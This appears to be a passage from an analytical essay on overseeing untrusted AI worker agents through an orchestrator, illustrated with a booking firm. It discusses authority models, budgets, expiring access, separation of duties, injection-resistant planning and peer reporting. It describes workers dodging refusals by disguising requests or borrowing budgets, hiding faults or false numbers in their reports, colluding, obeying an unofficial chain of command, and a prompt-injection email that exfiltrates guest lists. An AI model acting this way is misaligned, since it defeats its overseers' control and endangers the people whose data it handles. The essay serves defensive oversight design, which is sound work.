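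The two routes lead to different behaviour when blocked. A worker that wants more computing power may respond to a refusal by asking for storage instead, borrowing another worker's budget or disguising its next request. In July, the agents' informal coordinator could likewise represent a shared aim and organise new projects around it. A habit of adding 3% can't adapt to a refusal, so a firm limit would stop the budget from growing.

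Selection could still get around the limit by accident. Suppose a few workers forget to switch off their test servers between jobs, and so finish the next job sooner. If the orchestrator holds them up as an example, the others will start leaving servers running too. The firm will again use more computing than it needs, although nobody has tried to avoid the limit. But this takes time, and it can only spread methods that some worker has already stumbled on. An organisation therefore seems able to gather resources for a long time without any part of it representing that aim, but some part probably has to represent it if the organisation is to overcome a series of new obstacles quickly.

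Selection might also produce an organisation that has a unified aim. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper about legal liability for AI agents, argues that a corporation run by AI systems with conflicting goals would run out of resources, so the survivors would behave as coherent agents. This is a prediction about many corporations competing over time, not an experimental result. A single firm with 20 worker models has no comparable competition unless its engineers regularly replace whole teams and copy the most successful ones.

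An orchestrator might discover a plan to gain more computing by reading its workers' reasoning, but the best evidence of unplanned growth would be the total computing they gained over many cycles. It could also refuse a request and watch the response. If several workers soon started asking for storage they had never needed before, at least one of them might be pursuing a wider aim. If nothing changed, habit would be a more likely explanation, but a worker with a plan could also accept the refusal and wait for a better opportunity.

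## What can the orchestrator block, and what does it need to do so?

An orchestrator can refuse a request for more storage without knowing why the worker made it, but knowing when to refuse is harder. Even an orchestrator that can reject any proposal may approve nearly all of them because it can't tell which ones are bad.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a company's board but limited control over what it does. A trusted orchestrator could end up in the same position with its workers.

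### Approving what it can't evaluate

In Aghion and Tirole's basic model, a principal (the boss) hires an agent to look into several possible projects. At first, neither knows what the projects are worth, and at least one is so bad that picking at random would be worse than doing nothing. By making an effort, the principal can learn the projects' values with probability E, and the agent with probability e. An informed principal chooses the project it likes best, worth B. An uninformed one can only accept or reject the agent's favourite, which is worth αB to the principal on average. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely their interests match. Leaving out the cost of its own effort, the principal expects to gain:

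E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

Suppose the booking firm's 20 workers face 200 decisions a day, and the orchestrator has time to study 40 of them properly, so E is 0.2. Let B be 100, e 0.9 and α 0.7. If the orchestrator approves the proposals it hasn't studied, each decision is worth 20 + 50.4 = 70.4 on average, compared with 20 if it rejects them. It therefore does better to approve them, and the workers' choice prevails in 72% of cases, although the orchestrator has formal authority over all of them.

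Adding workers makes this worse. With 40 workers and 400 decisions a day, E falls to 0.1, each decision is worth only 66.7, and the share of decisions that the workers control rises to 81%. But the firm's total daily gain, before the cost of the extra workers, rises from 14,080 to 26,680, so a firm that looked only at output would keep adding workers as its orchestrator lost control. Aghion and Tirole similarly conclude that, in a sense, the best organisations are always overloaded.

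Workers could make checking easier by sharing what they know, but a self-interested worker may prefer not to. Suppose a worker gets b from its own favourite project and βb from the principal's favourite. In the model, the worker gains by helping the principal investigate only if β is greater than e. If β is 0.5 and e is 0.9, it keeps quiet because it expects more from getting its own way. An orchestrator that relies on its workers' reports would therefore learn least from the workers whose interests differ most from the firm's, unless training had made them report honestly.

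The model also assumes that the agent's favourite project always does the principal some good, which operators can't assume about untrusted workers. Suppose 1% of proposals would cause a loss L, and the rest are worth 70 each. Approving a proposal unread is then worthwhile only if 0.01 × L is less than 0.99 × 70, which means L must be below 6,930. The orchestrator could reasonably approve small code changes this way, but not actions that might do a hundred times as much harm as a proposal usually does good. To apply this rule, it has to know how much damage a type of action could do, which is much easier than finding the one harmful proposal in a hundred.

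### Limits that don't require better judgment

Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with cases in which both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, such as embezzlement or tax evasion. In those cases, more checking always makes the agent behave better. The orchestrator can detect that a worker with a budget of 100 units has used 130, even if it can't evaluate the worker's database design.

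An uninformed principal can also use its veto to demand evidence. If it knows that one type of project is harmful, it can withhold approval until the agent proves that its proposal is of a different type. At the booking firm, the orchestrator could refuse to release a new query until it had run the query on invented guests and confirmed that no names appeared in the website's logs. The worker's assurance would not be enough, because the method depends on evidence that the orchestrator can verify. Even with the test, the orchestrator might approve a poor design or miss a rare leak.

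A worker could ignore a written rule, so software outside the models has to enforce these limits. OpenAI's measures for its own long-lived agents include sandboxing (confining their actions to a closed-off environment), automatic review and separate agent identities.

A fixed computing budget that only the engineers can raise would stop the workers' use from growing by 3% a cycle. It would also limit how much computing a hostile worker could use, even if nobody had identified that worker. But it wouldn't prevent misuse within the limit, and it wouldn't cover storage or paid outside services.

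Fixed budgets also reduce output when jobs need more than expected. Suppose each of the 20 workers does one job a cycle, and most jobs need 100 units but one in ten needs 130. If every worker gets 100, an average of two jobs fail each cycle. Giving every worker 130 would prevent these failures but raise the total from 2,000 units to 2,600. The firm could instead keep a reserve of 120 units, which would cover four large jobs and be enough in about 96% of cycles. The orchestrator would still have to decide which requests to believe, but a worker that deceived it could gain no more than 120 extra units.

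Setting access rights to expire keeps workers from gradually accumulating them. Suppose each of 20 workers needs one new right a month, for a week at a time. If rights never expire, the workers will have 240 more after a year. If each right lasts a week, only about five are active at any moment. A worker can still do damage during that week, or copy guests' records and keep the copy. Jobs that overrun also have to wait for the orchestrator to decide whether to renew their rights. If it renews every right automatically to save time, rights will accumulate as if they never expired.

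Separation of duties means that no worker can complete a dangerous action alone. The booking firm already reserves guest records and releases for different workers. It could restrict the orchestrator in the same way, by letting it approve spending but not edit the spending records. A worker that misled the orchestrator then couldn't use it to hide the evidence. This protection fails if the workers needed to complete an action collude. It also delays work if every release waits half an hour for a second worker, which would add six hours to a project with 12 consecutive releases.

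Some actions are irreversible, such as emailing every guest or deleting the only copy of a backup. Requiring an engineer's approval for these would protect the firm even when the orchestrator was wrong. If the workers propose ten such actions a day and each takes 15 minutes to review, the engineers spend two and a half hours a day on them. A broader rule that covered 100 actions a day would require 25 hours of review, and the engineers would probably start approving requests unread, like Aghion and Tirole's overloaded principal. But a narrow rule may miss actions that only look reversible. For example, the firm can withdraw a faulty release, but that doesn't help if strangers have already seen guests' names through it. Approval can also be slow, since a request made at six in the evening may wait until the next morning.

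The orchestrator could instead let workers start without approval and stop them if something goes wrong. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation. Because stopping causes a loss of its own, the principal overrules the agent only when doing so would prevent a larger one. Suppose halting a half-finished database change causes a loss of 50, because another worker has to restore the old version. If the orchestrator is certain the change is harmful, it should stop it when letting it finish would cause a loss of more than 50. If it thinks there is only a 2% chance of harm, as it might after a typical alarm, the possible loss would have to exceed 2,500. Contingent delegation lets ordinary work proceed quickly, but it allows small harms and can't reverse damage that has already happened.

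### Fixing the plan before reading the reports

A related problem is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model will read. For example, a guest's email to the booking firm could include an instruction to forward the guest list to an outside address.

One type of defence fixes the plan before any model reads the email. A planner sees only the engineers' request and writes every step, including who may receive the results. A separate model with no power to act then reads the email and returns only the information specified in the plan, such as a booking date. Ordinary software carries out the steps. The hidden instruction cannot change the steps because the planner never saw it.

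An orchestrator could use the same design to avoid following instructions in its workers' reports, but this would protect it only partly. The defence treats the text as hostile but assumes that the models will do their jobs honestly. A worker with its own aim may not need to add a step, because it can write code with a hidden fault or report a false number, and the software will pass the result to the next step as planned.

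A fixed plan also requires the orchestrator to know enough at the start to write it. It can't plan how to speed up the pages before a worker has found out what is slowing them down, and if it writes a new plan after reading that worker's report, the worker has influenced the plan. As a compromise, it could prepare plans for the four most likely causes and use the report only to choose among them. A dishonest report could then lead it to choose the wrong plan, but only one it had already judged acceptable. If the cause was something else, the engineers would have to decide what to do.

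Planning everything in advance lowered the score of Nielsen and colleagues' Conductor by only about one point on self-contained exam questions. A fixed plan would probably reduce performance more at the booking firm, where much of the necessary information becomes available only after work begins.

### Leaving the choice to people

Drexler's proposal in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* removes some of the orchestrator's authority by dividing a large task into four jobs.

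| Job | Who does it | At the booking firm |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing | AI models that compete to write plans and criticise them | Several workers suggest ways to speed up the pages |
| Choosing | People, with advice from AI systems that compete to find problems | The engineers pick a plan |
| Executing | Specialised agents that carry out small tasks | Workers change one query at a time |
| Overseeing | Specialised AI systems that monitor the work and report to people | The orchestrator compares progress and spending with the plan |

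The orchestrator would still monitor budgets and deadlines, which are fairly easy to measure, but it would no longer choose the plan. People would also have more time for each choice, since the engineers might select one plan a week, while the orchestrator in the earlier example makes 200 decisions a day.

People face the same capability gap. If the engineers can't evaluate a database redesign, they may follow their AI advisers, who would then have the real authority. Drexler relies on competing advisers to expose flaws in one another's advice. That works only if the advisers don't collude and the engineers can tell a real flaw from an invented one.

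Carro and colleagues found that debate helped human judges more than weaker AI judges, which gives some support for leaving the choice of plan to people for now. But a well-chosen plan can still go wrong during execution. The engineers could choose a sensible plan for faster pages and never see the instruction that sends guests' names to an outside company. Drexler expects people to update plans as problems appear, but they can do so only if the overseeing systems notice and report the problems.

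### Whose instructions should a worker follow?

During the July incident, agents accepted assignments from a second chain of command that had no official authority. Since the start of 2026, developers have published more explicit rules about which instructions their models should follow.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, gives a Claude model that directs other Claude models as subagents the authority of an operator or a user over them. Operators are normally businesses that build products with Claude, and users are the people who interact with those products. The orchestrator should treat its subagents' output as information, not as instructions it has to follow. A participant's role depends on its position in the conversation, not on what kind of entity it is.

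Under these rules, a worker has no right to command an orchestrator just because the worker is stronger. A worker also doesn't have to obey another worker that posts "GO", unless that worker's role entitles it to give instructions. But the passage on orchestrators is about Claude models directing other Claude models, so a firm that mixed models from several companies would have to check that they all followed compatible rules.

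The rules protect the orchestrator's formal authority more than its real authority. A report with the sentence "the only safe option is to add six servers" contains no command, but an orchestrator that can't evaluate the claim may still add the servers.

Anthropic wants Claude to treat an operator roughly as an employee treats a fairly trusted manager. Claude should follow an unusual instruction, even without an explanation, if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it, but give the operator less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm increases. A worker at the booking firm could accept an odd request to rename some files but question an order to send the logs to an outside company. This would be a useful check on the orchestrator's mistakes, though it could cause trouble if a worker wrongly concluded that a proper instruction was harmful.

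Anthropic also wants Claude to comply with genuine requests from the company to pause or stop, even if Claude disagrees, because doing nothing is rarely harmful. This applies to requests from Anthropic itself, so the booking firm's workers may not respond to the orchestrator in the same way. Anthropic adds on the web page for *Claude’s Constitution* that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document, and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. The firm would still need software that can stop a worker.

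OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" that resolves conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, developers and users by giving every instruction an authority level. A model working as an agent should fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. A worker told only to speed up a website's pages should therefore think carefully before buying servers, even if the orchestrator didn't mention hosting costs.

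OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the document that contains these rules, on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version updates the chain of command and adds guidance on context, oversight and agency. Developers direct applications within OpenAI's limits, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developers. If the same principle applied to an orchestrator, it couldn't give its workers more authority than the firm's engineers had given it. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

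Rules about instructions don't limit what a worker can technically do. According to OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, a guide to a feature still in beta, the main agent and its subagents share the same model and available tools. This is convenient for cooperative work, but it provides neither a separate trusted orchestrator nor a separation of duties. The booking firm would have to restrict its workers' tools in some other way.

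### Should workers know who is in charge?

A worker can give the orchestrator's instructions the right weight only if it knows which messages come from the orchestrator. Fukui (2026), in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, studied teams of five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5, including some that lacked this information. Some teams had an open leader and some had no leader. In the rest, a hidden orchestrator edited the group's messages, and the workers saw the results as automatic updates to team policy.

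In one part of the study, an automated system running a shared home made increasingly abusive demands of the team. Fukui converted three measures to a common scale, then calculated "dissociation" as a team's share of private writing plus its count of protective words minus its count of sexual words. Among teams with long ethical instructions, those with a hidden orchestrator scored about one standard deviation higher than those with an open leader. The hidden orchestrators chose private writing for 44% of their actions, compared with 22% for open leaders and 11% for the hidden orchestrators' workers.

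These measures are very indirect. Fukui acknowledges that nobody systematically checked whether the keywords matched the states they were supposed to represent, and calls this the study's most serious measurement limitation. A simpler explanation for the private writing is that the hidden orchestrator had little reason to address the other members, because its instructions said they couldn't directly see its statements.

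In the other part of the study, teams reviewed a software specification with three planted errors. All 125 teams appeared to find at least one, whoever was in charge, and Fukui concludes that checking output alone would miss the dissociation. But this score was also based on keywords, and all 60 teams that reviewed a specification without planted errors used at least one of those keywords. Words linked to two of the errors were several times more common when the errors were present, which suggests that the teams noticed them. The third error concerned privacy, which the teams often discussed anyway.

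None of the workers had a hidden aim, and all the agents were copies of the same model, so the study can't show whether a hidden orchestrator is better or worse than a visible one at stopping untrusted workers. Fukui's advice to avoid hidden orchestrators in safety-critical systems is still reasonable, because a worker can't check whether an instruction came from an orchestrator it hasn't been told about.

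### Workers that report one another

An orchestrator that can't find a fault by itself may be able to confirm one that a worker points out. Suppose a worker reports that line 212 of a colleague's code writes guests' names to a public log. The orchestrator only has to run that part of the code and look at the log, which is much easier than searching the whole release. Aghion and Tirole's distinction between verifiable information and mere suggestion applies here too, so the orchestrator should ask for evidence it can check and treat an unsupported accusation with more caution.

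The firm also has to decide how confident a worker should be before it reports. If a confirmed report earns R points and an unconfirmed one loses P, a worker that maximizes its expected points will report when its confidence is above P / (P + R). With a reward of 4 and a penalty of 1, the threshold is 20%. For a possible leak of guest data, the firm might want reports at 5% confidence, which would require a reward 19 times the penalty. The orchestrator would then have many more mistaken reports to check. The reward would also have little effect on a worker that put some other aim ahead of points.

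A worker could also misuse the system against a rival, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it complained to management in the vending machine game. When one worker accuses another, it would be safer for the orchestrator to pause the disputed action until it has checked the evidence than to shut down the accused worker immediately.

Workers may be easily persuaded not to report another agent. None of the agents in the July incident reported the attack to a human, and *How to control an agent swarm* (Krishnan, 2026) describes them as gullible and liable to pick up instructions from one another. The booking firm should let workers send a report before discussing it with the agent it accuses, and let them send reports about the orchestrator to the engineers.

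Reports can also provide information that blocking alone does not. Krishnan points out that OpenAI's usual guardrails would mostly have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, but that this doesn't tell us whether the agents would still have wanted to carry it out. If the booking firm's software refuses a worker access to guests' records, the records are safe for the moment. The firm learns more if it logs the refusal and a second worker reports that the first has been asking colleagues to fetch the records for it.
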